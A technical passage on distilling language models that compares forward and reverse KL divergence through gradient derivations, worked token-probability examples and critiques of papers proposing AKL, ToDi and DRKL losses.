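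On ordinary web text, the mixture of three softmaxes improved the small GPT-2's perplexity only from 18.72 to 18.63. The version with several softmaxes and further changes reached 18.29. In the 10% of contexts where its softmaxes pointed to different words, its gains were about three times the size of its gains in the other 90%.

### How much the bottleneck matters in large models

A larger D does not necessarily remove the problem. Chang and McCallum compared how close sets of related embeddings were to linear dependence in models of different sizes. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, did better than the small GPT-2 on analogy words but worse on words with similar meanings.

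Later theoretical results are more reassuring about the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens, and support this with experiments on trained matrices.

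Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove that 2k dimensions are enough to represent every uniform distribution over k tokens. At D = 4,096, that covers any choice of 2,048 equally likely tokens. But the result requires any k of the embeddings to form a face of the solid that has the embeddings as its corners. If "woman" and "king" are opposite corners of an exact parallelogram, the diagonal between them is not a face, so an even split between them is impossible at any D.

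Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the limit more directly on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Izzo counted how often each token followed each of about 84,000 contexts in the training data. Izzo then fitted an output layer with D = 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and let the hidden vector for each context take any value. This fit matched the counts far more closely than even the largest trained model did, so something other than rank limits the models' accuracy on these contexts. It is still unknown whether the same D would suffice for many more contexts, such as those in the roughly 300 billion predictions made during training.

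Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer causes problems mainly during training. In the models they examined, it kept 95–99% of the gradient's norm at the logits from reaching the earlier layers. They also trained models with the same 2-billion-parameter design but output layers of different rank. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about a sixteenth as much training text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as partly limiting what models can express in practice. For one prefix in a large model, though, treating every positive distribution as reachable is a reasonable approximation unless embeddings are nearly dependent.

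### Measuring mode-seeking and mean-seeking

For token distributions, we can replace the picture of peaks and valleys with measurements that do not depend on how the tokens are numbered. A mode-seeking student gives too little probability to some of the teacher's high-probability tokens. Wu and colleagues define the head of the teacher's distribution as the smallest set of tokens that together have at least half the probability, and add up the absolute differences between teacher and student over that set. This total can obscure which tokens the student underweights. In the four-word example, the forward-KL fit removes a total of 0.40 in probability from "woman" and "king", and the reverse-KL fit removes 0.39, all from "king". As a result, "king" keeps 56% of its target probability in the forward-KL fit and 14% in the reverse-KL fit.

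A mean-seeking student gives too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The two unlikely words have a combined probability of 0.10 in the target, 0.50 in the forward-KL fit and 0.375 in the reverse-KL fit.

A student's entropy can also be higher or lower than its teacher's. The exponential of entropy, called the effective support size, is easier to interpret because it equals k for a uniform distribution over k tokens. It is 2.8 for the four-word target, 4 for the forward-KL fit and 3.1 for the reverse-KL fit. The reverse-KL fit is therefore more spread out than the target, even though it neglects "king". Because a student can be mode-seeking and still have higher entropy than its teacher, the measurements have to be read together.

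Zucchet and colleagues made such measurements on a 4-million-parameter transformer trained on artificial text whose true next-word probabilities were known. The model put probability on words that could not come next, and its entropy was too high. Among contexts equally common in training, its predictions were worse where more words were possible. This looks like mean-seeking, and the training loss was a form of forward KL. But they did not train a reverse-KL model for comparison, and they attribute the errors to limited capacity, small embeddings, short training and sampling noise.

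For whole responses, the most useful measurement is the number of distinct correct solutions in a fixed number of samples. A student that has lost some of the teacher's approaches to a problem will find fewer. Simpler measures of diversity can mislead. Self-BLEU, which Na and colleagues use, measures how much the wording of samples overlaps, so it counts two phrasings of one solution as diverse. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate diversity without regard to correctness, so a student could score well with varied wrong answers. Counting distinct correct solutions avoids both problems but requires a way to check answers and a rule for when two solutions are the same. The more common pass@k records only whether at least one of k attempts is correct.

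## Fitting a single next-token distribution: both directions share one minimum

A student with free logits for one prefix can copy the teacher's distribution for that prefix exactly, so forward and reverse KL have the same minimum. Wu and colleagues base their objection to the usual rule on this fact. They say the rule assumes continuous distributions and a single-peaked student. Their introduction gives a Gaussian as an example of such a student, but a later section says the rule assumes a Gaussian student specifically. They then prove that gradient descent on the logits of a softmax can settle only at the shared minimum, for either direction of KL.

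### The gradients at the logits

Raising the logit z(j) raises q(j) and takes probability from every other token in proportion to its size. In symbols, the derivative of q(i) with respect to z(j) is q(i)(1 − q(j)) when i = j and −q(i)q(j) otherwise. Substituting this into the two KL formulas gives

forward KL: ∂KL(p||q) / ∂z(j) = q(j) − p(j)

reverse KL: ∂KL(q||p) / ∂z(j) = q(j) [log(q(j)/p(j)) − KL(q||p)]

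The forward gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) describes the reverse gradient as a centred log-ratio weighted by q. The log-ratio is centred by subtracting its average under the student, which is KL(q||p).

For the teacher (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the student (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the gradients are:

| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward-KL gradient | Reverse-KL gradient |
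|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.186 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.300 | −0.162 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.024 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so both objectives lower the first logit and raise the second. Reverse KL also raises the third logit a little, although the student already gives that token the right probability. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), an on-policy distillation paper, gives the general condition that reverse KL lowers a token's logit only if its log-ratio is greater than KL(q||p). The third token's log-ratio is 0, which is below the divergence of 0.237, so its logit rises.

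A small step on either objective raises the third token's probability above 0.1, because lowering the first logit frees some probability and the softmax shifts part of it to the third token. Both objectives lead the student to the teacher, but not in a straight line.

### Why the gradients vanish only at the teacher's distribution

Training can stop only where the gradient is zero for every token. For forward KL, this means q(j) = p(j) for every j.

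For reverse KL, softmax keeps q(j) above zero, so the bracket must be zero for every token. The log-ratio log(q(j)/p(j)) is then the same for all tokens, so q is a constant multiple of p. Both distributions sum to one, so the constant is one and q equals p. Wu and colleagues reach the same result by comparing tokens in pairs.

Therefore, neither objective has a second local minimum or a saddle point at any finite logit values. In the classical example, by contrast, reverse KL has a local minimum at each peak.

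Wu and colleagues also tested the two objectives on toy distributions, starting both from the same student distribution. After 200 epochs, both students matched the target, whatever its shape. In another toy run, the two students differed in the early epochs but had converged by epoch 250. These runs illustrate the proof, but they fit one distribution at a time, so they provide little evidence about language models.

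The number of epochs does not carry over to real training either. In the toy runs, an epoch is a pass over one distribution. In Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, an epoch was about 440 updates (14,000 training examples in batches of 32), and each update used many prefixes.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SelecTKD*, a paper on choosing which tokens to distil, say the same about a wider group of losses, including skewed KL, which compares the teacher's distribution p with a mixture αp + (1 − α)q of the teacher's and the student's. For any α below one, the mixture equals p only when q equals p, so the minimum is still at q = p. They also distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model into one with 1.5 billion parameters and found similar final performance across the losses, which they see as consistent with the shared minimum. But a short run with a much smaller student may end far from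 that minimum, and students with similar scores can have different distributions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the choice of loss mattered little in that setting than that the students converged to the same distribution.

### The argument from convexity

A shorter argument uses convexity instead of gradients. With the teacher fixed and positive on every token, both divergences are strictly convex in the probabilities q(j), because each is a sum of one-token terms whose second derivatives, p(j)/q(j)² for forward KL and 1/q(j) for reverse KL, are positive. If two different distributions shared the lowest value, their average would have a lower one, so there is only one minimum. It is at q = p, where the divergence is zero.

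This argument also applies when the student cannot match the teacher but its possible distributions form a convex set, meaning one that contains all mixtures of its members. For example, if every token must have a probability of at least 0.001, each direction still has a single minimum, though the two minima may differ. The single Gaussians in the classical example do not form a convex set, because a mixture of two different Gaussians is not a Gaussian, so there can be several local minima.

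*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same reasoning for reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty. Expected reward minus the penalty is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities, so there is one optimum. If the reference model gives every action a positive probability, so does the optimal policy. But that policy can still put nearly all its probability on one action and leave another with one in a billion, so the paper's conclusion that the policy cannot collapse is too strong.

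Training adjusts the logits, and a loss that is convex in the probabilities may not be convex in the logits. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) studied both KL directions in reinforcement learning in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*. They point out that forward KL is convex in the logits of a softmax but reverse KL generally is not.

For example, suppose the target gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and d is the difference between the student's two logits. Forward KL is then log cosh(d/2), and reverse KL is log 2 minus the student's entropy. Both have their only minimum at d = 0. As the student becomes more lopsided, forward KL keeps growing, but reverse KL levels off at log 2 (about 0.69), so it is almost flat far from the minimum.

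The flat region slows training but doesn't trap it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Mei and colleagues that, for softmax policies with separate logits for each state, policy gradient training on expected reward plus an entropy bonus converges to the optimum exponentially fast. With a single state, that objective equals a constant minus a positive multiple of reverse KL, so the result also covers fitting one token distribution with exact gradients.

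Zucchet and Linderman show that the gradients of the two objectives agree to first order near the minimum. When q(j) is close to p(j), the log-ratio is approximately (q(j) − p(j))/p(j), and KL(q||p) is much smaller. The reverse gradient is therefore approximately q(j) − p(j), which is the forward gradient. For the teacher (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and a student at (0.51, 0.39, 0.1), the forward gradients are 0.01, −0.01 and 0, and the reverse gradients are 0.00998, −0.00996 and −0.00002.

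The approximation requires the log-ratio to be small for every token. A token with probability 0.0001 under the student and 0.000001 under the teacher has a log-ratio of 4.6, even though the two probabilities differ by less than 0.0001. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a student can closely match its teacher on all the likely tokens and still fail this condition.

### Discrete outcomes with a restricted student

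Unlike a single Gaussian, a softmax over a vocabulary has discrete outcomes and can match any positive target. How far the result extends depends on which of these differences matters. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to flexibility, which they illustrate by fitting a two-parameter Gaussian and then a categorical distribution, which gives each outcome its own probability. The Gaussian shows the usual contrast between the two directions, while the categorical can match the target under either. They conclude that the mode-seeking and mean-seeking intuition holds when the family is so limited that even its best fit has a KL divergence above zero. However, switching to the categorical also makes the outcomes discrete, so the illustration alone cannot rule out continuity as the cause of the contrast.

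Minka's example of two binary variables, which showed the same contrast with discrete outcomes, does rule it out. Two-word city names give a version in text. Suppose the teacher completes a sentence with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.5, and each word is one token. The student samples both words at the same time and independently. It gives "New" probability a and "Los" probability 1 − a, and it gives "York" probability b and "Angeles" probability 1 − b.

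The forward KL is

−½ log(ab) − ½ log((1 − a)(1 − b)) − log 2

and is lowest at a = b = 0.5. All four combinations then have probability 0.25, so half of the student's answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". This is mean-seeking. The remaining divergence is log 4 − log 2 = log 2, or about 0.69.

Reverse KL is infinite if the student ever produces "New Angeles" or "Los York". Because the student chooses each word independently, it can avoid both only by always giving the same city. The best fit is therefore mode-seeking, with "New York" every time or "Los Angeles" every time. Its divergence is −log 0.5 = log 2, which matches the formula of Zhang and colleagues for copying one component of a mixture. The best fit under forward KL also has a divergence of log 2, but it covers both cities and produces the mixed names as well.

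With ten equally likely two-word names that share no words, the forward-KL student would produce a real name only 10% of the time, while the reverse-KL student would always produce the same real name.

The example does not depend on exact zeros, which a softmax teacher cannot produce. With 0.49 for each city and 0.01 for each mismatch, the best fit under forward KL is still even, while the best fit under reverse KL puts about 0.95 on one answer. Under reverse KL, a student that starts with even choices is at a saddle point, and there are two equally good minima, so the proof that there is only one stationary point no longer applies. The set of distributions the student can produce is also not convex, because an even mixture of "always New York" and "always Los Angeles" is the original target, which independent choices cannot produce.

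If the student can choose the second word after seeing the first, it can match the original target exactly. It gives "New" and "Los" probability 0.5 each and follows "New" with "York" and "Los" with "Angeles". Both divergences are then zero. The outcomes are still discrete, and only the student's family has changed.

| Outcomes | Student's family | Best forward-KL fit | Best reverse-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
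| Points on a line, two distant peaks | One Gaussian | Broad, covering both peaks | Narrow, on one peak |
| Points on a line, two distant peaks | Mixtures of two Gaussians | The target | The target |
| Two-word city names | Words chosen independently | All four combinations equally | One city |
| Two-word city names | Second word depends on the first | The target | The target |

The two directions have different minima when the family is too restricted, as in Minka's example. Discreteness matters only because a single categorical distribution is easy to make fully flexible. Wu and colleagues' first assumption, a single-peaked student, is one kind of restriction, and independence between words is another. GX-Chen and colleagues describe "independent categoricals" as flexible distributions in the caption to their illustration. That is true when each categorical covers a complete outcome, but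 not when each covers one word of a longer answer.

### Where models choose tokens independently

Non-autoregressive translation models predict all the words of a sentence in parallel, which is faster than writing token by token as ordinary (autoregressive) language models do. In the simplest version, each word is independent of the others given the source sentence. If the source has two good translations, the model can therefore mix words from both, which is known as the multimodality problem. These models are usually trained with cross-entropy, so they make the same errors as the forward-KL fit does with the city names. A common remedy is to train on translations written by an autoregressive model, which vary less, so the target has fewer alternatives.

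Diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, have the same restriction within each step. A model that fills two blanks in the same step usually samples each token from its own distribution, so neither choice can depend on the other. In the city example, a perfectly trained model would give "New" and "Los" 0.5 each in the first blank and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Filling both at once would produce a mismatch half the time. If the model instead filled one blank and then recomputed the distribution for the other, it would always produce a real city. Using more steps weakens the restriction but makes generation slower.

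### Discrete and continuous actions in reinforcement learning

Chan and colleagues compared the two directions in experiments with discrete and continuous actions. In their setting, an agent estimates the value of each action and trains its policy towards a target that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/τ). The temperature τ controls how spread out the target is. The policy was a softmax for discrete actions and a single Gaussian for continuous ones.

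One of their small tasks has two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". With a softmax policy, they found no significant differences between forward and reverse KL. They also made a continuous version, in which the agent picks a number between −1 and 1 and positive numbers mean "switch", and ran 1,000 policies per setting for 500 gradient steps each. The forward-KL policies ended up with larger standard deviations and were further from the best policy for the original task, while the reverse-KL policies converged slightly faster. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference, because they computed the integrals numerically in this experiment.

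Another task had continuous actions, a single state and two reward peaks, one 1.5 times as high as the other. The forward-KL surface had one minimum and the reverse-KL surface had two, as in the classical example. But at high temperatures, the reverse-KL optimum also lay between the peaks, because choosing one of them would have reduced entropy too much. In a maze with a misleading exit and neural-network policies, forward KL explored more when actions were continuous, but the two directions behaved very similarly when actions were discrete.

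Chan and colleagues suggest that a likely reason is the difference between the policy families, since only the softmax can represent several modes. They also mention that learning a Gaussian's standard deviation may make training less stable. Because they changed the action type and the policy family together, their experiments do not separate the two explanations either. They propose trying more flexible policies on continuous actions next.

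On standard benchmarks, they found almost no difference between the two directions in eight discrete tasks and only minimal differences in four continuous ones, even though the continuous policies were single Gaussians. Their findings therefore cannot be summarised as a difference for continuous actions and none for discrete ones. They suggest that the action values in these benchmarks mostly have one peak, so the Gaussian can come close to the target. They did not measure the shape of the targets, but if this is right, the results fit the idea that the rule depends on how badly the family fits the target.

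The discrete results are also limited evidence about language models. Their smallest task has two actions, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, many with tiny probabilities.

### What the proof requires

Wu and colleagues prove that forward and reverse KL end at the same distribution if the logits are free at every prefix, the teacher gives every token a positive probability, and training runs to convergence. They conclude that neither mode-seeking nor mean-seeking appears in language-model distillation, which is a broader claim than their proof supports.

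Logits are free when training can change the distribution for one prefix without changing any other. In a real model, prefixes share parameters, and the gradient for a parameter is the sum of the logit gradients from many prefixes, each multiplied by the parameter's effect on that logit. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) writes out this step for both directions. The sum can be zero even when the individual logit gradients are not, because the terms from different prefixes can cancel. The proof shows only that the logit gradients vanish together at q = p, so it does not rule out other stopping points for a model with shared weights.

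With free logits, the choice of texts that supply the prefixes also does not matter, provided that every prefix appears. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that if the policy can match its target in every state, the weight given to each state hardly matters as long as it is positive. However, no training run covers every possible prefix. A language model can handle new ones only because it shares weights across prefixes, and the proof leaves out this sharing.

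A teacher that is a softmax over the same vocabulary has full support, meaning it gives every token a positive probability. Storing only the teacher's most likely tokens and treating the rest as zero removes full support. Reverse KL is then infinite for every softmax student. Forward KL stays finite, but its gradient is never exactly zero at finite logits, so the student can only approach the target. The same is true of training on single observed tokens, where the target gives one token all the probability.

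Convergence is the condition that ordinary training is most likely to miss, even for a single prefix. *LEAF-OPD* points out that the reverse-KL gradient is multiplied by the student's own probability, so the direct gradient on a token the student neglects is very small. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.999 and 0.001, the gradient at the neglected token's logit is −0.499 for forward KL and −0.007 for reverse KL, about 70 times smaller. Both gradients lead towards the same minimum, but if training stops early, the reverse-KL student may still look mode-seeking.

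## How the two directions differ before training converges

A student with free logits converges to the teacher's distribution under either direction of KL, but its intermediate distributions differ between the two, and real training runs stop well before convergence. *ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared trained students with their teachers on the training data. A GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters had a correlation of only about 0.48 with its teacher's next-token distributions after 20 epochs, and a TinyLLaMA student with 1.1 billion parameters reached about 0.6 after 10. Limited capacity may explain part of the shortfall, but these students were still far enough from their teachers that the choice of direction can matter.

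### One gradient step

Suppose the teacher assigns three tokens the probabilities p = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), and the student assigns them q = (0.90, 0.01, 0.09). The student gives the second token almost no probability and the third 4.5 times the teacher's probability. Forward KL is 1.58 and reverse KL is 0.64. The table shows the gradient at each logit and the student's probabilities after one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.

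| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient | After forward step | After reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.856 | 0.908 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.120 | 0.081 |

The forward step more than doubles the second token's probability, while the reverse step barely changes it. The second token's log-ratio, −3.9, is by far the largest of the three in absolute value, but the factor q(j) in the reverse gradient removes nearly all of its effect. The reverse step mostly lowers the third logit.

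Each step also moves one token further from its target probability. The forward step takes a lot of probability from the first token, and the softmax gives most of it to the third, which already had too much. The reverse step raises the probability of the first token, which is already nearly twice its target. Reverse KL does not lower that token's logit because its log-ratio of 0.608 is just below the student's average of 0.644.

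If training stopped here, the reverse-KL student would look mode-seeking, with 91% of its probability on one of two equally good tokens. But the imbalance was already there when training began, and reverse KL had not corrected it.

### How a small starting probability slows recovery

With two tokens, we can calculate how long the correction takes. In this example, the teacher gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the student starts with a small probability on one of them. The table shows the training time until the student's probability for that token reaches 0.1, assuming small steps. Training time is the number of steps times the learning rate.

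| Starting probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 4.9 | 87 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 620 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, training from a starting probability of 0.001 takes about 49 steps with forward KL and 870 with reverse KL. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability adds 2.3 to the forward time and multiplies the reverse time by about seven.

Reinforcement learning theory has a general version of this. The exponential convergence of softmax policies trained with an entropy bonus, which carries over to fitting one token distribution by reverse KL, comes from Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. They prove that every step shrinks the distance between the current logits and the optimal ones, ignoring any shift common to all logits. In KL terms, a step with learning rate s, for s up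 to 1, multiplies the distance by at most

1 − s · minⱼ q(j)

They also show that the smallest probability never drops below some positive constant, which depends on the starting logits. Convergence is therefore exponential, but the guaranteed rate can be tiny. In the three-token example, the bound guarantees a reduction of 1% per step at s = 1. The actual reduction is 1.6%, compared with 13% for the forward step. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 0.00002, so the bound guarantees almost no reduction per step. This is a worst-case bound, though, and the errors it allows to persist can be on tokens that matter little.

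Mei and colleagues also give an example in which training depends on the initial policy, but it omits the entropy term, so it is not a case of reverse KL. Three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 iterations. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it first moves towards the second-best action, while the probability of the best action falls, and it needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best action.

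Reverse KL can produce that initial fall too. If the three-token student starts at (0.90, 0.001, 0.099) instead, one reverse step lowers the second token's probability from 0.001 to 0.00094, because its logit rises less than the first token's. The entropy term in reverse KL guarantees that the neglected token recovers eventually, but not that it starts recovering at the first step.

In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) extend the exponential rate, in the limit of very small steps, to policies whose logits are linear in fixed features. This setup resembles a language model's output layer more than separate logits do. They assume that the features can represent the relevant action values up to a shift for each state. The constants in their key inequality again depend on the current policy.

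Language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. If the logits were the parameters, this would cancel much of the factor q(j). In a real model it does so only partly, because most parameters affect every token, and tokens with large gradients dominate each parameter's gradient. The times in the table therefore indicate where reverse KL is slow, but they don't predict how long a real run would take.

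### Close to the teacher, the choice disappears

When q is close to p, both divergences reduce to the same quadratic:

½ Σ (q(j) − p(j))² / p(j)

The first difference between them is in the cubic terms, whose coefficient for forward KL is twice that for reverse KL. To see how far the agreement between the gradients reaches, take students on the straight line from the teacher (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) to the student (0.90, 0.01, 0.09):

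| Distance along the line | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.041, −0.048, 0.007) | (0.040, −0.048, 0.008) |
| 50% | (0.205, −0.240, 0.035) | (0.152, −0.201, 0.048) |
| 90% | (0.369, −0.432, 0.063) | (0.073, −0.151, 0.079) |
| 100% | (0.410, −0.480, 0.070) | (−0.032, −0.045, 0.077) |

When the student gives the second token a probability of 0.25, about half the correct value, forward and reverse KL still make similar corrections. They differ mainly when the student gives that token a probability close to zero.

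Zucchet and Linderman conclude that the choice of divergence matters only if the student cannot represent the teacher or starts far from it. By this reasoning, the two directions should differ less for a student that starts as a copy of its teacher, or has already been fine-tuned on similar text, than for one that starts from scratch.

Forward KL corrects the student faster than reverse KL where the teacher's probability is large and the student's is small. Close to the teacher, both objectives have the same quadratic approximation, which weights each token's logit error by its probability p(j), so both are slow to correct the logits of rare tokens.

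### Whether forward KL fits the head first

Wu and colleagues argue that forward KL first fits the head of the teacher's distribution, the tokens with high teacher probability, because it gives them a larger weight in the loss. In their account, reverse KL first fits the tail, the tokens with low teacher probability, because a small p(j) makes the ratio q(j)/p(j) large. In their toy run of 250 epochs, forward KL was closer to the teacher in the head and reverse KL was closer in the tail at epochs 5, 15 and 25.

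The three-token step is consistent with their finding. By their definition, the head consists of the first two tokens, since no single token reaches half the probability. The forward step reduces the total absolute error in the head from 0.89 to 0.83 but raises the error in the tail from 0.07 to 0.10. The reverse step raises the head error slightly, to 0.90, and reduces the tail error to 0.06.

The results depend on the starting point. If the student starts with a probability of one third for each token, its error is 0.31 in both the head and the tail. One forward KL step reduces both errors to 0.22, and one reverse KL step reduces them to 0.13. The two gradients point in exactly the same direction here, but the reverse gradient is 2.3 times as long, so a larger learning rate for forward KL would remove the difference.

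When the student gives tail tokens too little probability, forward KL corrects the tail more strongly than reverse KL does, which is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues describe. At q = (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0002), the gradient on the third token is −0.0198 for forward KL and −0.0009 for reverse KL, a ratio of about 21.

How strongly each direction acts on a token depends on whether the student gives it too little or too much probability. Early in training, head tokens often get too little and tail tokens too much, which would explain why Wu and colleagues' description fits their toy run. The same dependence would also explain why *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* makes what looks like the opposite claim, that reverse KL supervises the tail poorly. Reverse KL acts strongly on a tail token with far too much probability but hardly at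 all on one with far too little.

That paper includes a toy experiment with 1,000 and 50,000 possible outcomes. With 1,000, the two objectives differ at epochs 50 and 100 and reach similar solutions by epoch 300. With 50,000, reverse KL is much closer to the teacher at epoch 300. The paper's explanation is that reverse KL concentrates on the few tokens to which the student gives substantial probability, while forward KL acts on the whole vocabulary. This can't hold for every starting distribution, because a student that begins with equal probabilities for 50,000 tokens gives each one only 0.00002. For a token with a teacher probability of 0.1, the forward gradient is −0.1, while the reverse gradient is at most a few ten-thousandths in magnitude. Plain gradient descent from this start would therefore raise the probabilities of the important tokens much faster with forward KL.

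### Adaptive mixing of the two directions

From the head-and-tail description, Wu and colleagues derive a combined loss, Adaptive Kullback–Leibler divergence (AKL). At each position they add up the absolute differences between teacher and student over the head, g(head), and over the tail, g(tail). The loss is

AKL = [g(head) · KL(p||q) + g(tail) · KL(q||p)] / [g(head) + g(tail)]

In the three-token example, the weights are 0.93 for forward KL and 0.07 for reverse KL.

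They compared the losses on their GPT-2 teacher and student and on a 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA distilled into TinyLLaMA. They scored the students' responses to three sets of instructions out of 100 using Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer.

| Student and test set | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mixture | AKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Dolly | 23.46 | 22.62 | 23.36 | 23.88 |
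| GPT-2, S-NI | 16.63 | 17.88 | 17.83 | 19.15 |
| GPT-2, UnNI | 19.27 | 19.35 | 20.37 | 21.97 |
| TinyLLaMA, Dolly | 22.24 | 23.95 | 24.08 | 24.40 |
| TinyLLaMA, S-NI | 28.07 | 28.90 | 30.98 | 31.37 |
| TinyLLaMA, UnNI | 26.93 | 27.89 | 30.48 | 31.05 |

Reverse KL is ahead in five of the six rows, by 0.08 to 1.71 points, and behind by 0.84 points in the other. The two TinyLLaMA students scored within a point of each other on each of four standard multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks.

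The scores are averages over five random seeds, but the seeds vary only the sampling of responses, so they don't show how much two training runs with the same loss would differ. One of the paper's own checks suggests the difference could be more than a point. Moving the threshold that defines the head from 0.5 to 0.45 raised AKL's score for TinyLLaMA on UnNI from 31.05 to 32.48, and moving it to 0.55 raised it to 32.38. It is hard to see why small changes in opposite directions would both help this much unless runs vary by about the same amount, which is more than the 0.96 gap between forward and reverse KL on the same test.

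Wu and colleagues also swapped AKL's weights, so that a large error in the head increased the weight of reverse KL. The GPT-2 student then did worse on all three test sets than with the original AKL or the equal mixture, which supports the way AKL assigns its weights.

The scores by task type only loosely follow the usual rule. On TinyLLaMA, reverse KL was better at brainstorming, 19.40 against 15.59, as *MiniLLM*'s argument about open-ended writing would suggest. But it was also better at classification, 51.39 against 47.01, where *MiniLLM* predicts that forward KL will work well. Forward KL was better at answering questions about a given text and at extracting information. Each of these scores covers only part of a 500-prompt test set. GPT-4's diversity ratings were nearly equal, 5.23 for forward KL and 5.30 for reverse KL.

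### Correcting each token separately

AKL applies the same two weights to every token at a position. Jung and colleagues think this is too coarse, and their method, ToDi (Token-wise Distillation), sets a weight for each token. They start from the derivative of each token's term in the sum with respect to the student's probability:

forward KL: −p(j)/q(j)

reverse KL: log(q(j)/p(j)) + 1

When the student underestimates a token, the derivative of forward KL is large and negative. When it overestimates one, the derivative of reverse KL is above 1, while that of forward KL is close to zero. They conclude that forward KL pushes underestimated tokens up and reverse KL pulls overestimated tokens down. They therefore criticize reverse KL for its weak push on underestimated tokens and forward KL for its weak pull on overestimated ones.

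The derivatives treat each probability as if it could change independently. Because the probabilities must sum to one, only differences between the derivatives have any effect, and softmax then multiplies them by q(j). This changes the picture for the first token in the example. Its reverse derivative is 1.61, which looks like a strong pull downwards, but the gradient at the logit is −0.03, a slight push upwards. Reverse KL pulls an overestimated token down harder than forward KL only if

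log(q(j)/p(j)) + p(j)/q(j) − 1 > KL(q||p)

The left side is 0.73 for the third token, above the divergence of 0.64, and 0.15 for the first, below it. The rule from Jung and colleagues is therefore most reliable for large overestimates and when the overall divergence is small.

ToDi multiplies a token's forward term by p(j)/(p(j) + q(j)) and its reverse term by q(j)/(p(j) + q(j)), and treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient. In the example, the forward weight is 0.35 for the first token, 0.98 for the second and 0.18 for the third. With free logits, the gradient is still zero only at q = p.

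*Diversity-Aware Reverse KL* finds a different fault, overconfidence. It singles out the target token m, the next token in the training text, and splits reverse KL into two parts:

KL(q||p) = KL(target or not) + (1 − q(m)) · KL(other tokens)

The first part compares only how much probability the teacher and student give to the target. The second compares how they divide the rest, after rescaling the other tokens' probabilities to sum to one. Raising q(m) shrinks the second part's factor, 1 − q(m), so the student can reduce this part without bringing the other tokens' proportions closer to the teacher's. The second part therefore pushes the target's logit up unless those proportions already match, in which case it has no effect on it.

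That explains the odd result for the first token in the worked step. If it is the target, the first part contributes a gradient of 0.201, which would lower its logit. The second part contributes −0.233, because the student's split between the second and third tokens is badly wrong. The sum is −0.032, so the logit rises.

The remedy, diversity-aware reverse KL (DRKL), replaces 1 − q(m) with a constant γ, set to 0.5 or 1 in the experiments. The second part then no longer affects the target's logit, and errors among the other tokens count fully even when the student is confident. The table compares all the losses on the worked example, with AKL's weights also held constant.

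| Loss | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.07 |
| Reverse KL | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| AKL | 0.38 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| ToDi | 0.35 | −0.49 | 0.14 |
| DRKL, γ = 1, first token as target | 0.20 | −0.51 | 0.30 |

All three modified losses restore the second token about as strongly as forward KL does, and ToDi and DRKL also cut the third more strongly. For DRKL, this depends on which token the text contains. If the target is the second token, its DRKL gradient is only −0.045, about the same as with ordinary reverse KL. DRKL therefore helps tokens to which the student assigns too little probability only when they are not the target.

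*ABKD*, another distillation paper, describes the trade-off more generally as a balance between concentrating on tokens with large errors and concentrating on tokens where the student is confident. The factor q(j) in the reverse gradient produces the second kind of concentration.

### Measured gains

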